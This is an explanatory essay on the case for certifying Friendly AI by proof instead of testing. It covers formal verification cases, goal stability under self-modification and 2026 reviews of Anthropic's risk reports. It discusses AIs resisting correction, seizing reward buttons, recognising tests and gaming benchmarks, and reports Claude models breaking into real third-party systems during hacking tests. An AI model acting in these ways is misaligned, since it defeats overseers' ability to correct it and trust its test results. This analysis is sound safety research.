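# Mathematical proof instead of testing as the standard for certifying Friendly AI

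## Testing, proof and the Singularity Institute's problem

Friendly AI means an artificial intelligence more capable than humans whose goals are, and remain, good for humanity. The name comes from the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of advanced AI, and mainly from its researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky. In the 2000s, Yudkowsky and the institute held that nobody could certify such a machine by testing it, because the machine would later rewrite its own program. They wanted a mathematical proof that its goals would stay the same when it did.

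Brian Atkins, Sabine Atkins and Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute in 2000, according to the EA Forum's *Machine Intelligence Research Institute*. For several years it mainly wrote about the problem for the public, tried to influence intellectuals and co-hosted a conference, the Singularity Summit, according to the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In December 2012 a separate organisation, Singularity University, acquired the Summit, and the institute agreed to change its name so that people would stop confusing the two. MIRI (2013) announced the new name, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, and said the institute would now focus only on research. Reprints of the older papers carry the new name.

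Yudkowsky (2006), in the draft of a book chapter on AI and global risk, capitalised "Friendly" to distinguish it from the everyday word. "Friendliness" is the corresponding property. He was writing about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning an AI able to learn and act across roughly the range of tasks that humans can. *Reducing Long-Term Catastrophic Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, by Yudkowsky, Salamon and colleagues, traces the worry about such machines to I. J. Good, who suggested in 1965 that a machine clever enough to improve itself would find further improvements and soon far surpass human intelligence.

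Takeoff is the period in which an AI goes from roughly human ability to far greater ability. A "hard" takeoff happens too fast for people to intervene. An AI self-modifies when it rewrites its own program or builds a successor to replace it. The AI has goal stability if every successor pursues the same goals as the original program.

An AI that can change its goals will not necessarily want to. Yudkowsky compared this to a pill that would make him enjoy murder. He would not knowingly take it, because he now prefers that people not die. He worried that an AI rewriting itself might accidentally change goals it meant to keep. To rule that out, he looked to the methods engineers use to prove computer chips correct.

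### A thousand passed tests and one proof

Suppose a programmer wants to know whether a routine correctly sorts lists of numbers into ascending order. One way to check is behavioural testing, which means judging a system by what it does on a sample of situations, without proving anything about the rest. The programmer draws a thousand lists at random, and the routine sorts them all. If it failed on three lists in every thousand, it would pass all these tests only about one time in twenty (0.997 to the power 1,000 is about 0.05). So the programmer can be fairly confident that the failure rate is below about 0.3% for lists drawn in the same way. That may not hold for much longer lists, or for lists that arrive nearly sorted. The programmer can't test every list either, because there are about 2 × 10^96 different lists of just ten 32-bit numbers.

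Mathematicians do not accept evidence of this sort as settling a general claim, and Harrison's *Formal Proof* (2008) gives an example of why. Fermat conjectured that every number of the form 2^(2^n) + 1 is prime after seeing that this holds for n from 0 to 4. It fails at n = 5, where 641 divides the number, and nobody has found another prime of that form since. Harrison, who verified arithmetic routines for Intel, wanted programmers to adopt the mathematicians' standard. "This routine is correct" means that the routine does the right thing for every input, while a test checks only one input.

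A proof needs a specification, an exact statement of what the routine must do. For sorting, the output must be in ascending order and contain the same numbers as the input, each appearing the same number of times.

A simple sorting routine goes through the list from the left and slots each number into its place among those already handled. The proof that it works rests on an invariant, a property that stays true through every step of a process. The invariant here is that after k steps, the first k numbers are in order and the whole list is still a rearrangement of the original. This holds at k = 1, since a single number is always in order. If it holds after k steps, slotting in the next number makes it hold after k + 1. It therefore holds when k reaches the length of the list, and at that point the invariant is the same as the specification. The proof doesn't depend on which numbers the list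 contains or how many there are.

That was an informal proof, and a tired reader could miss a mistake in it. A formal proof derives its conclusion from stated axioms in steps that a machine can check. Yudkowsky described how engineers produce one for a chip with 155 million transistors. A person chooses the intermediate results, a complicated program fills in the steps between them, and a simple program checks every step.

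The checking program should be a sound verifier, meaning that it never approves an unsafe system, though it may reject some safe ones. Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a verifier that rejects everything is sound. In the sorting case, "unsafe" means "does not meet the specification", and a sound verifier rejects a correct routine if the proof supplied with it has a gap. Some rejections of correct routines are unavoidable, because no procedure can decide for every program whether it sorts correctly. Yudkowsky noted that the same limit applies even to multiplication, and that engineers still build reliable multipliers by choosing designs they can understand.

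Trying to prove a program correct can reveal that it is broken, as happened with the sorting routine TimSort. Tim Peters designed TimSort for Python in 2002, and Java and Android later adopted it. De Gouw and de Boer put the number of devices running it well into the billions. They tried to prove the Java version correct and failed because it relied on an invariant that it did not maintain. Only large inputs in a particular order trigger the resulting crash, so random lists were unlikely to reveal it. Programmers had already met the error and patched it, but CWI, the Dutch research centre that reported the work, says de Gouw found the patch wrong. In *OpenJDK's Java.utils.Collection.sort() Is Broken*, de Gouw, Rot and colleagues (2015) worked out when the routine crashes, wrote a corrected version that was no slower, and checked mechanically that the bug had gone. The proof took more than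 two million inference steps.

Java's other standard sorting routine fared better. In *Proving JDK's Dual Pivot Quicksort Correct*, Schmitt and Ulbrich report a successful proof, although an invariant stated in a source code comment was false. Testing the output could not have revealed this mistake in the programmers' stated reasoning, because the program itself was correct.

### Where a proved program can still fail

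A proof shows that a mathematical model of a program meets a mathematical specification. Harrison points out that this leaves gaps between the specification and what people actually want, and between the model and the physical machine. The proof, or the program that checks it, may also contain an error.

A specification is easy to get wrong. If the one for sorting required only that the output be in order, a routine that always returns an empty list would be provably correct. MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* describes a subtler case from cryptography. Michael Rabin proved in 1979 that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring a large number. Ron Rivest soon noticed that an adversary could break it much more easily by tricking the user into decrypting a message of the adversary's choosing, which the definition of security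 had not covered. For an AI, the gap between the specification and what its designers intended could be far wider. In a chat that Metaqualia (2004) posted to a mailing list, Yudkowsky imagined a young AI whose goal leads it to make people smile by making them happy. With its goal unchanged, the AI later becomes much more powerful and satisfies that goal by filling the universe with tiny smiley faces.

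Assumptions about the hardware and the environment can fail as well. The standard example is binary search, which finds an item in a sorted list by repeatedly looking at the middle and discarding half. Jon Bentley published a version that he had proved correct and then tested, but it contained a bug, which Bloch (2006) explains in *Extra, Extra*. The program finds the middle by adding the two end positions and halving the sum. Bentley's reasoning was sound for whole numbers, but computer integers have a limit. In Java the limit is 2^31 − 1, and a larger sum wraps round to a negative number, so the program looks for an item at a position that does not exist. The bug appears at about a billion items, a size nobody contemplated in the 1980s. Bloch had put the same bug into Java's own library, where it remained for some nine years before it broke someone's program. Mergesort, a common sorting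 method, is open to it too.

A recent case shows the same gap with far stronger tools. Lean is a programming language and also a proof assistant, a program for writing and checking formal proofs. In early 2026 Kim Morrison, one of its developers, used the AI coding agent Claude Code to build a file-compression library in it. *My Lean 4 Experience and the Future of Software* (2026) gives the central theorem: for every input under one gibibyte, compressing and then decompressing returns exactly the original data. About 105 million runs on machine-generated inputs exposed no memory fault in the library itself, but they did expose a flaw in a part that nobody had verified and a bug in Lean's runtime, the supporting code on which every Lean program depends. The tester's account, *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug*, identifies the runtime bug as a buffer overflow, a write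 past the end of the memory set aside. The theorem remained true, but it was narrower than it sounds, since two routines that only copied the data would also satisfy it.

A proof can also contain errors. MIRI cites a digital signature scheme whose inventors published a security proof in 2007. Two years later other cryptographers easily broke the scheme because of an unnoticed mistake in a four-page argument. Machine checking removes most such mistakes, but the checker itself can be wrong. In September 2026 the security company Trail of Bits presented a bogus short proof in *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026), which Lean had marked as correct. The bug that let it through affected every stable version of Lean up to 4.33.1. The usual defence is to keep the kernel, the part that must be trusted, very small, or to have the prover write out its proof for a much simpler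 program to check. Lean (2026) lists several kernels written by different people in different languages, so that a mistake in one need not be repeated in another.

None of this shows that testing could replace proof. Harrison observes that testers also need correct reference answers and a realistic test environment. For example, Intel discovered the division bug in its Pentium chip while using that chip as the standard for checking the next one. Bloch concluded that programmers have to both prove and test their programs, and should still expect bugs.

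### Three claims in one thesis

The institute argues that an AGI that rewrites itself will become a program its makers never tested, with abilities that may make it impossible to correct. On this view, they can be justified in trusting its goals only if they have proved beforehand that the rewriting preserves those goals.

The case for certifying Friendly AI by proof instead of testing rests on at least two claims, that testing is insufficient and that proof is necessary. It usually comes with a third, that proof is attainable. People on both sides have often treated the case as a single claim and accepted or rejected it whole.

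The easiest claim to defend is that testing is insufficient. *Tiling Agents for Self-Modifying AI (OPFAI #2)*, from 2013, argues that statistical testing does not suit self-modifications that could cause a catastrophe, such as changes to the code that represents the AI's goals. But whether testing is enough depends on the stakes. Most of the world runs on software that has been tested but never proved correct, and a sorting routine that fails once in a billion runs is usually good enough.

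The claim that proof is necessary goes further than the claim that tests fall short, since someone could accept the second and look elsewhere for confidence, perhaps to a slower takeoff or to keeping people able to correct the machine. MIRI bluntly said, "If we don't prove it correct, it definitely won't work." Yudkowsky was more careful in a December 2008 post, which MIRI quotes. He called provably correct or "provably noncatastrophic" self-modification "the only way I can see" to build a Friendly AI, which leaves open that others might find another way. MIRI also did not think proof was sufficient. It said a proved design "might work", and its staff avoided the phrase "provably Friendly" because readers took it for a guarantee. They also doubted that anyone would need to verify an entire AGI, and suggested that verifying a top layer that controls the rest might be enough.

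Such a proof may be necessary but unattainable, in which case nobody should build the machine. In 2005 Yudkowsky wrote only that he hoped provably correct rewrites would be manageable for an AI that could reason at least as well as a human mathematician. A commenter in the discussion *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 1* was more pessimistic, arguing that cryptographers still get both their proofs and their definitions of security wrong after decades of practice. The commenter thought that proving an AGI Friendly looks harder and that there won't be decades to get it right.

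How a theorem bears on these claims depends on what was proved, on what assumptions and about which system, and on what tests could have shown instead. Bentley proved that an idealised search program finds its item, assuming that integers have no upper limit. A single test on a large enough array would have exposed the difference between that program and one running on a real computer.

Yudkowsky described the proof he wanted most clearly in a comment on *Creating Predictably Beneficial AGI* (2010), by Ben Goertzel, an AGI researcher then affiliated with the institute. He hoped to prove that "this AI will try to maximize this goal function given its beliefs", and that it will preserve this whole property as it modifies itself. The proof would cover only events inside the processor and would assume, as Yudkowsky had written in *Technical definitions of FAI* (2005), that the chips behave as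 their designer said they would. Goertzel replied that this would make the AI "internally" Friendly but leave open whether it was "physically" Friendly, that is, good in its effects on the world. His deliberately extreme example was a race of aliens who destroy any planet that produces a being with an IQ above 1,000. Nobody had written the AI, and its makers would have to choose a design that allowed the proof Yudkowsky wanted.

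## Why tests before takeoff were held to prove too little, 2001 to 2008

Yudkowsky did not at first ask for a proof. In June 2001 the institute launched his *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, a near-book-length account of how to design a benevolent AI. He defined Friendliness by behaviour, which has to stay good however far the AI advances. This definition excludes safeguards that work only because the AI is not very clever or believes something false, since they may work well for a while and then fail completely. He also thought designers should assume that nobody could restrain such an AI by force.

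In a passage on perfect software, Yudkowsky imagined designers who know for sure that their software is perfectly reliable and can explain why to people who don't program. He meant this as an ideal to hold in mind before making the tradeoffs of a real project. For the real project, the book has sections on layered mistake detection, a hardware "flight recorder" and "Singularity-safing", subtitled "In Case of Singularity, Break Glass". No section heading mentions proof or verification. The book comes closest to the later argument in a footnote, where Yudkowsky wanted a programmer of Friendly AI to keep a "professionally paranoid" awareness of the risks even when all the evidence so far counts against them. So a clean record would not have satisfied him in 2001 either, though he gave no standard there for what would.

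### The change of mind in 2002

In the blog post *The Magnitude of His Own Folly* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky described looking back in late 2002 at the AI designs he had proposed in 1997 and realising what they would have done, insofar as they were coherent enough to do anything. He had never had code ready to run, but he refused to take comfort in that because he had intended to go ahead. In 2001, after noticing the problem of Friendly AI, he had still argued for full speed, while carefully allowing for the chance of a fundamental mistake. He now thought that the risk he had been willing to tolerate would have killed him.

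Before 2002, Yudkowsky had been willing to go ahead without full knowledge. Afterwards he put the burden of evidence on whoever wanted to build. When other would-be builders of AGI told him they did not know that their designs couldn't work, he thought they sounded like someone asking how he could be so sure they wouldn't win the lottery. He compared going ahead to stepping on ground that might hide a landmine, and wrote that the only rule that would have saved his earlier self was "I will not proceed until I know positively that the ground is safe."

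The lottery comparison depends on how rare good designs are. In his 2006 draft, Yudkowsky described working cars as a tiny fraction of all the ways to arrange a car's atoms, and he thought of Friendly AI in the same way. Suppose, for illustration, that one design in a million would stay Friendly after takeoff, and that tests catch 999 of every 1,000 that would not. About a thousand bad designs would then pass for every good one, so a design that passed would still almost certainly be bad. The weak point in this argument is the one-in-a-million figure, because designers don't choose at random, and those who understand what they are building start with far better odds. How much better depends on how well they understand it, which is why Yudkowsky kept returning to the designers' understanding.

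These arguments do not yet demand mathematics, because safety can be positively known in other ways. A mine-clearance team, for example, can know that a field is safe by probing every square metre of it. A commenter on the post went further, arguing that any robust enough solution would have to be "proof-based programming", and gave the example of an overflow error that raises the value an AI places on cheesecake from 10^-3 to 10^50. But a proof that assumes integers without a limit can also miss an overflow, as Bentley's binary search shows.

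### The case against relying on tests

Oxford University Press published the finished chapter, *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2008), in a collection on global catastrophic risks. In the draft, Yudkowsky compared AI builders with civil engineers. An engineer certifying a bridge for 30-ton vehicles picks one design that can be analysed and adds a safety margin, without needing a theory of every possible structure. It is fine if the bridge could hold much more. Yudkowsky feared that AI builders would work more like alchemists, accumulating algorithms that seemed to work and expecting a friendly result without being able to explain where the friendliness came from.

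His case against trusting tests in that situation has four premises:

1. Tests before takeoff sample only the situations that a weak AI meets or can bring about.
2. Takeoff changes both what the AI is able to do and which options are open to it.
3. Good behaviour in a weak AI fits many different goals, including some that would be disastrous in a powerful one.
4. If the AI behaves badly after takeoff, nobody will be able to correct it.

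If all of these hold, then passing tests before takeoff does not justify trusting the AI afterwards.

To show how a sample can mislead, he retold a story about the US Army, which he warned might be apocryphal. Researchers trained a neural network to spot camouflaged tanks, using 50 photographs with tanks and 50 without. The network correctly classified another 100 photographs that they had kept out of the training, but the Pentagon found that it did no better than chance. It had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones, because the researchers had photographed the tanks on cloudy days and the empty forest on sunny days.

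The test in the story was good by ordinary standards. A network that guessed would get 100 photographs right about once in 10^30 attempts, so the researchers had good reason to think theirs could tell their two sets apart. But they had no evidence about photographs taken on other days. *Context disaster*, a later statement of the argument on Arbital, an explanatory website to which Yudkowsky contributed, makes the same point with barrels. Random draws from Barrel A can support a statistical guarantee about future draws from that barrel, but not about draws from Barrel B.

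Arbital adds that draws from one barrel can still be informative about the other if the two are similar. Drug trials, crash tests and driving exams all depend on this. Early tests can therefore still be useful when the context changes, but only to the extent that the old and new contexts are similar. More draws from the first barrel cannot establish that similarity, so someone has to argue for it from knowledge of what is in the barrels.

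The conditions an AI faces after takeoff differ from those in its tests partly because the AI can change them. In 2001 Bill Hibbard had proposed that simple machines should learn to recognise happiness in human faces, voices and body language, and that designers should then build this learned recognition into more powerful machines as their basic emotional values. Yudkowsky objected that this could end like the scenario in his 2004 chat, with a powerful AI satisfying its smile classifier by mass-producing tiny smiley faces. While the AI was weak, "make people happy" and "produce things the classifier counts as smiles" led to the same actions, so testing its actions could not have shown which goal it had.

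Hibbard answered that the tank story does not apply to reinforcement learning in general, where a system keeps learning from the consequences of its actions. By 2004 he had also revised his proposal so that people's expressions of agreement would reinforce the machine's recognition of happiness. The tank network was fixed before the Pentagon saw it, whereas a system that people keep correcting can learn to ignore clouds. This reply is reasonable, but it helps only while people can keep correcting the system, and Yudkowsky would not let a design depend on that. He ruled out plans that assume programmers can monitor the AI or rewrite it against its will, or that they control a reward button, because a smarter AI could take the button from them.

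The argument therefore depends heavily on the claim that nobody can correct a failure after takeoff. The first three premises also apply to plenty of ordinary software, such as a sorting routine given a longer list than anyone tested. People accept this because they can fix the routine. Yudkowsky treated it as obvious that nobody could modify an AI of superhuman intelligence without its consent. This is plausible for an AI that suddenly surpasses everyone, but much less obvious for one that is better than people at some things and worse at others, and that runs on machines they own.

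### A billion chances to go wrong

Yudkowsky also wanted near certainty for a reason that does not depend on the AI meeting unfamiliar situations. Near the end of the 2006 draft, he imagined people who never age but eventually die in accidents. To have even odds of lasting a million years, such a person would need an annual risk of death below about seven in ten million. He applied the same reasoning to humanity and concluded that it had to reduce each of the dangers it faces "to nearly zero".

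In 2013 Yudkowsky applied the same thought to self-modification, in a reply to Joshua Fox, who wanted work on stopgap safety measures to continue alongside the theory of Friendly AI. Yudkowsky argued that if each rewrite an AI makes to itself has some chance of damaging its goals, and that chance stays the same however well earlier rewrites went, then damage becomes practically certain over a billion rewrites. On this argument, someone who gives a heuristic design a 40% chance of working underestimates the risk, which is close to 100%.

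If each modification has a chance p of damaging the goals, the chance that they survive n modifications is (1 − p)^n. For a 99% chance of surviving a billion modifications, p has to be about 10^-11. A developer relying only on tests to establish this would have to run modifications and look for damage. N independent trials without a failure give 95% confidence that p is below roughly 3/N, as with the thousand random lists in the sorting example.

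| Chance of damage per modification | Chance that goals survive a billion modifications | Clean trials needed to show the chance is this low |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in a million | below 10^-400 | 3 million |
| 1 in a billion | 37% | 3 billion |
| 1 in 100 billion | 99% | 300 billion |

So to show by testing that the AI would probably get through a billion modifications, the developer would need about 300 billion clean ones, 300 times as many as the AI will ever make. The problem of the two barrels also remains, because the tested modifications would have to be of the kind the AI will make later, at levels of ability it has not reached.

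Yudkowsky's answer was to avoid a separate chance of error at each modification. An AI rewrites itself inside a computer chip, where events are highly predictable, so he thought it should be possible to find one method that covers all the modifications, much as a proof covers every input to a multiplier. The developer then takes one risk, that the reasoning is wrong, instead of a billion small ones. If there is a 10% chance that the reasoning rests on a false assumption, the AI's goals have about a 90% chance of surviving, whether it modifies itself ten times or a billion. He said this would not make the AI completely safe.

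The calculation is correct, but it supports a narrower conclusion than he drew. He wrote that "any" such chance of error adds up to near certainty over a billion modifications. That is true if the chance is one in a million, but one in a trillion leaves a 99.9% chance of survival. He also gave no argument for the figure of a billion. An AI that altered the parts of itself governing its goals only a thousand times would need p to be about one in 100,000, which about 300,000 error-free trials could establish if they resembled the real modifications. That is an ordinary number of trials for a software company.

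The chance of damage, p, might also fall as the AI improves, since a better programmer makes fewer mistakes. If p is p1 at the first modification, p2 at the second and so on, the chance of surviving them all is the infinite product (1 − p1)(1 − p2)(1 − p3)… This stays above zero exactly when the sum p1 + p2 + p3 + … is finite, assuming no single step is sure to fail. If p starts at 0.5% and halves every time, the sum is 1%, and the goals have at least a 99% chance of lasting through any number of modifications. If p is instead 1% divided by the number of the modification, the sum grows without limit and the chance of survival falls toward zero, but so slowly that it is still about 81% after a billion modifications.

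Tests of an AI's first hundred modifications to itself do not reveal the chance of error at the millionth. Errors might even become more likely as the AI attempts more ambitious changes. Anyone who relies on the chance of error falling fast enough therefore needs some other reason to expect that it will. A proof could supply one, but so might well-understood engineering in which each version spends a growing share of its effort checking the next.

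Repair makes an even bigger difference. Suppose three copies of the AI carry out each modification separately, and any two that agree can restore the third. Damage then survives only if two copies fail together. If each copy has a one-in-a-million chance of error, that happens about three times in a trillion, and the goals have a 99.7% chance of lasting through a billion modifications. Three million clean trials are enough to establish that each copy's error rate is one in a million, so repair reduces the amount of testing by a factor of 100,000.

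Running three copies of a program guards against error only if the copies fail independently, and copies of one program tend to share its misunderstandings. Suppose each copy errs on one modification in a million. If even one in 100,000 of those errors affects all three copies, shared errors occur at a rate of 10^-11 per modification, and showing by testing that the rate is no higher would still take 300 billion trials.

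In the 2013 discussion, one participant defended using several imperfect layers of security, arguing that an AI is less likely to beat two layers than to beat either one. Another expected an AI smarter than humans to find a single weakness that nobody had thought of and that would defeat every layer at once. The first replied that this credited the AI with magical powers. Both conclusions depend on how far the layers would fail together, which neither participant had a way to measure.

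Yudkowsky accepted a limited role for alarms. A developer could build in a check for a warning sign, such as the AI starting to look for ways to deceive its programmers, and shut everything down if it appeared. If that happened, he would abandon the whole approach as unsafe. He thought it suicidal to correct the fault and carry on. He also pointed out that the alarm has to survive self-modification. The AI would have to keep preferring to be suspended and examined when the alarm went off, and he considered giving an AI such goals a hard open problem.

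### Testing at every stage

Another participant in the same discussion thought both sides were arguing about the wrong thing. Everyone agreed that a loosely designed AI would be lethal in a sudden takeoff, but they disagreed about whether such a takeoff would follow soon after the first AGI. If it did not, some people might for a time keep powerful but imperfect systems under control while others finished one that could be trusted.

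The main objection to the case against tests is that an AI's ability may rise gradually. Developers would then not have to predict a superhuman machine's behavior from tests on a much weaker one. They could test each version, watch it in use and fix what goes wrong before building a slightly more capable one. Because each version would closely resemble the last, tests on one would be evidence about the next. People would also be able to correct the AI during most of its development, so an error need not be permanent.

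Yudkowsky expected a sudden jump, and he used the first nuclear reactor to explain how steady work might produce one. In 1942 the physicists in Chicago built up their pile of uranium and graphite layer by layer, and Enrico Fermi calculated that it would become able to sustain a chain reaction between the 56th layer and the 57th. Yudkowsky asked what would happen if each improvement an AI made to itself led on average to 0.9994 further ones. The chain would die out after about 1,700 improvements. With 1.0006 it could go on indefinitely. Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, carried on the dispute about takeoff at book length. ("Foom" is slang for a sudden takeoff.)

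The reactor shows that a jump is possible, but not whether AI has such a threshold or how long each round of improvement would take. Yudkowsky called the assumption of large jumps conservative, in the engineer's sense of planning for the bad case, though he also thought them likely. Planning for a sudden takeoff is sensible when being wrong would do so much harm, but an assumption made out of caution is not evidence that testing at every stage would fail.

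A better reply to the objection holds even if AI improves gradually. There will still be a first version that people can no longer correct, and all their test results will come from versions they could correct. That version may be only slightly more capable than the last, but the small difference can be enough for it to get away with resisting correction. Similarly, the 57th layer of Fermi's atomic pile was no different from the 56th, but adding it made the chain reaction self-sustaining. The AI might then act on a goal that it previously had no reason to act on.

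Gradual progress therefore weakens the case against tests but does not refute it. It makes early evidence more relevant and lets people repair faults, a possibility the calculation about a billion modifications leaves out. It also gives people time to find another basis for confidence, so they do not need one before anyone builds an AGI. But it cannot provide a test, under real conditions, of an AI that is free to refuse correction, and it helps only if the tests at each stage measure what they are supposed to.

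### What evaluators found in 2026

By 2026 developers were testing AI systems at every stage. Anthropic publishes reports on the risks its Claude models pose, and METR, a nonprofit that studies whether developers are on track to lose control of AI agents, reviews those reports. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (October 2026), Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes considered Anthropic's claim that the risk of catastrophe from misaligned models, those with goals their makers did not intend, was low as of July. Their best guess was that the claim was right, but mainly because the models were not capable enough to do such harm, and much less because of how Anthropic had trained them or guarded against them. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

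The review was fairly light. Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report, and Anthropic could veto publication, although it redacted nothing. Earlier in the year, METR had reasoned similarly about the risk that a model might automate research and development. In May, METR (2026) agreed that this risk was very low for Claude Opus 4.6 but found Anthropic's evidence inadequate. For example, Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no" when summarising a staff survey. Later evidence persuaded METR that the model could not do the work.

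These reviews do not support the claim that proof is necessary. The reviewers reached a judgement without any proof, and the case against tests allows for this, since people can still correct a machine that is too weak to do catastrophic harm. The reviewers criticised particular methods and evidence. Better tests, closer monitoring or more knowledge of what happens inside the models might address their criticism, and nothing in the reviews suggests that a proof about these models is within reach. A low risk in July 2026 also does not refute Yudkowsky, because his claim was about an AI after takeoff.

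The reviews have relied mainly on evidence that a model is too weak to cause a catastrophe. Tests can support that claim fairly well, but evaluators can no longer make it as models improve. The claim that a model has acceptable goals would remain useful, but the evaluators could not establish it.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) does argue for the claim about goals. It concludes that severe hidden misalignment is very unlikely, partly by inference from the company's experience with similar earlier models. The report also lists ways in which this reasoning could go wrong. Abilities and tendencies might change suddenly as models get larger, and "evaluation awareness", a model's recognition that it is being tested, might be more common than Anthropic believes.

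Evaluation awareness strengthens the case against tests whether or not a takeoff occurs. A model might misbehave occasionally in real use but never when it recognises a test. If it recognises nine tests in ten, a thousand clean results provide only as much information about real use as a hundred from a model that cannot recognise tests. If it recognises every test, the results provide no such information, and repeating the tests at each stage of a gradual takeoff does not help. Developers can make tests more realistic or look for signs that the model recognises them, but a model that gets better at recognising tests may also get better at hiding those signs.

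Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, pointed out that companies report how their models do on alignment benchmarks, standard tests of whether a model behaves as intended, but that outsiders can hardly tell whether training taught the models to game them. In her view, there were no settled methods for measuring whether an AI might try to undermine human control. A model that games a benchmark need not be hiding anything. It may have learned to do well only in situations that resemble the benchmark, like the network that learned about the weather.

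Four incidents that Anthropic disclosed over the summer bear on whether people can find and repair errors in time. *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, 2026) describes how Claude models broke into real third-party systems during tests of their hacking ability. The testers had told the models that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake gave them access. Anthropic found three of the incidents by searching about 141,000 transcripts, but that search missed some, and the fourth incident, which happened in January, came to light only in August. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found nothing else as serious.

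Here the models had been told that the test was not real when it was, so a model's beliefs about testing can presumably make it less careful as well as better behaved. As for repair, the company did find the incidents, and nobody lost control of anything, but one incident involving an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 went unnoticed for about seven months. METR had agreed in its *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, and was more confident because several weeks of public use had passed without incidents. The January incident took place in a test, so it does not contradict that record, but it does show how little an absence of known incidents may mean when nobody has searched thoroughly. A seven-month delay is tolerable for a model that people can still switch off, but would be far too long for an AI that was rewriting itself every day.

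Meanwhile, evidence that models are too weak has become harder to collect. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5, a newer Anthropic model, on 38 of its hardest software tasks and could not establish an upper limit on what the model can do. The evaluators still thought it unlikely that the model could fully and reliably automate frontier research projects lasting several weeks, partly because it sometimes misread subtle instructions and chose poor measures of success. But they would have needed more hard tasks to set a limit by testing alone. A security blogger's reading of the later risk report, *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), reported that Anthropic had raised its rating of the misalignment risk from "very low" to "low". The company had kept its rating for automated research at "low", but with less conviction, because models had reached the ceiling of its best task-based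 tests.

Automated research is also the ability closest to the self-improvement that worried Yudkowsky, since the models would help build their successors. In November METR returned to that part of the August report with much greater access to Anthropic's private data. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) again accepted that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but found it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold.

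## The 2005 proposal to prove an invariant of a self-improving program

On 21 January 2005, Yudkowsky suggested what a proof of Friendliness should establish in *Technical definitions of FAI* (Friendly AI), a short post to the SL4 mailing list. He had defined Friendliness by behaviour in 2001, but now defined it technically as "an invariant which you can prove a recursively self-improving optimizer obeys". An optimizer is a program that searches for actions leading to outcomes it ranks highly. It is recursively self-improving if it uses its abilities to improve those same abilities.

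He arrived at this definition by asking what a good model of an AI would look like. He called a model "technical" if it makes sharp predictions. For example, a forecast of 14 to 15 degrees is sharper than one of 0 to 30. For Friendly AI, he wanted a model that puts essentially all its probability on good outcomes. The model also has to be accurate, because a sharp prediction can be wrong. It would take the starting program and data as given, and assume that the chips work as their designer said.

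Real chips sometimes fail, so Yudkowsky wanted designers to allow for faulty transistors and for mistakes in the chip's specification. A single flipped bit should not be able to destroy the system. He pointed to *Nanosystems*, Eric Drexler's book on molecular machinery, in which Drexler combined unreliable parts into a logic unit with a calculated failure probability of 10^-64. Yudkowsky therefore expected a very small, known chance of hardware error rather than certainty.

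The programmers would write this model into the AI and ask the AI to verify its own code.

### How a property could survive every rewrite

The reasoning has the same form as the proof for the sorting routine. To prove that the program people switch on and all its successors have some property, it would be enough to prove that the first program has it and that any program with the property builds only successors that also have it. The conclusion would then hold however many times the program is rewritten, so a billion modifications would not each add a new chance of error.

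The fact about successors is much harder to prove, because the programmers can't know what the later programs will look like. Yudkowsky did not spell out a method, but one is to define the property so that a program has it if it pursues goal G and installs a successor only after proving that the successor has the property too. If programs with the property prove only true statements, every successor will have it, and the programmers don't need to foresee any particular successor.

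Yudkowsky divided the task into four problems:

1. Specify a class of invariants for which such a proof is possible.
2. Given one of these invariants, design a self-improving program that proves it will keep it.
3. Devise a framework, with a formal procedure for checking it, that translates a human intention into an invariant.
4. "Intend something good."

He solved none of them in the post.

Specifying a class of invariants is a problem because an invariant can be easy to keep and still be useless. If the invariant is that the program's text never changes, the program can't improve. An invariant that the program never sends more than a thousand bytes a second could hold through any number of rewrites, but it has almost nothing to do with the program's goals. A useful invariant has to keep the AI's goals fixed while leaving it free to change nearly everything else, including its beliefs.

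Yudkowsky's finished chapter in *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Bostrom and Cirkovic 2008) gives an example in which Charles Babbage lived before Copernicus, and programmers of that time built an AGI while believing that the Sun goes round the Earth. The AI could discover their mistake if they had understood how to learn from evidence better than they understood astronomy. An invariant that fixed the AI's astronomical beliefs would prevent this. An invariant could instead fix its method of learning and leave it able to correct the mistake, but that is much harder to write down.

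Yudkowsky allowed a program's proof that it keeps its invariant to be conditional. The program might prove, for example, that it is stable if Peano arithmetic is consistent. Peano arithmetic is a standard set of axioms for the counting numbers, and it is consistent if no contradiction can be derived from it. Gödel showed that these axioms cannot prove their own consistency unless they are inconsistent, so a program that reasons from them alone can't drop this condition. That would be a minor limitation, since hardly any mathematician expects a contradiction. A far more serious problem is that the program also needs to trust the proofs of successors that use the same axioms, which leads to the Löbian obstacle.

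### A true theorem that helps nobody

Solving both problems would still not make an AI Friendly. Yudkowsky showed this with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical description of an ideal agent that acts to get the most reward. AIXI needs unlimited computing power, so Yudkowsky imagined a version that could run on a physical computer, improve itself, and provably keep the invariant "maximize reward channel". In his example, each press of a green button attached to the machine raises the number on the reward channel.

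While the AI is weak, it can raise the number only by pleasing whoever presses the button. Once it can alter its own workings, it might make "reward channel" refer to an internal counter that it can increase by itself. The counter still fits the formal definition, so the theorem stays true and every successor maximises the reward channel, but the button no longer matters. Yudkowsky wrote that the proof would then have established "something unhelpful."

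Such a machine would still be dangerous. Yudkowsky's 2004 essay *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* describes an AI that has a reward button and ends up covering the solar system with ever-larger representations of its total reward. A larger total takes more digits to store, and the AI needs matter to build the memory that holds them.

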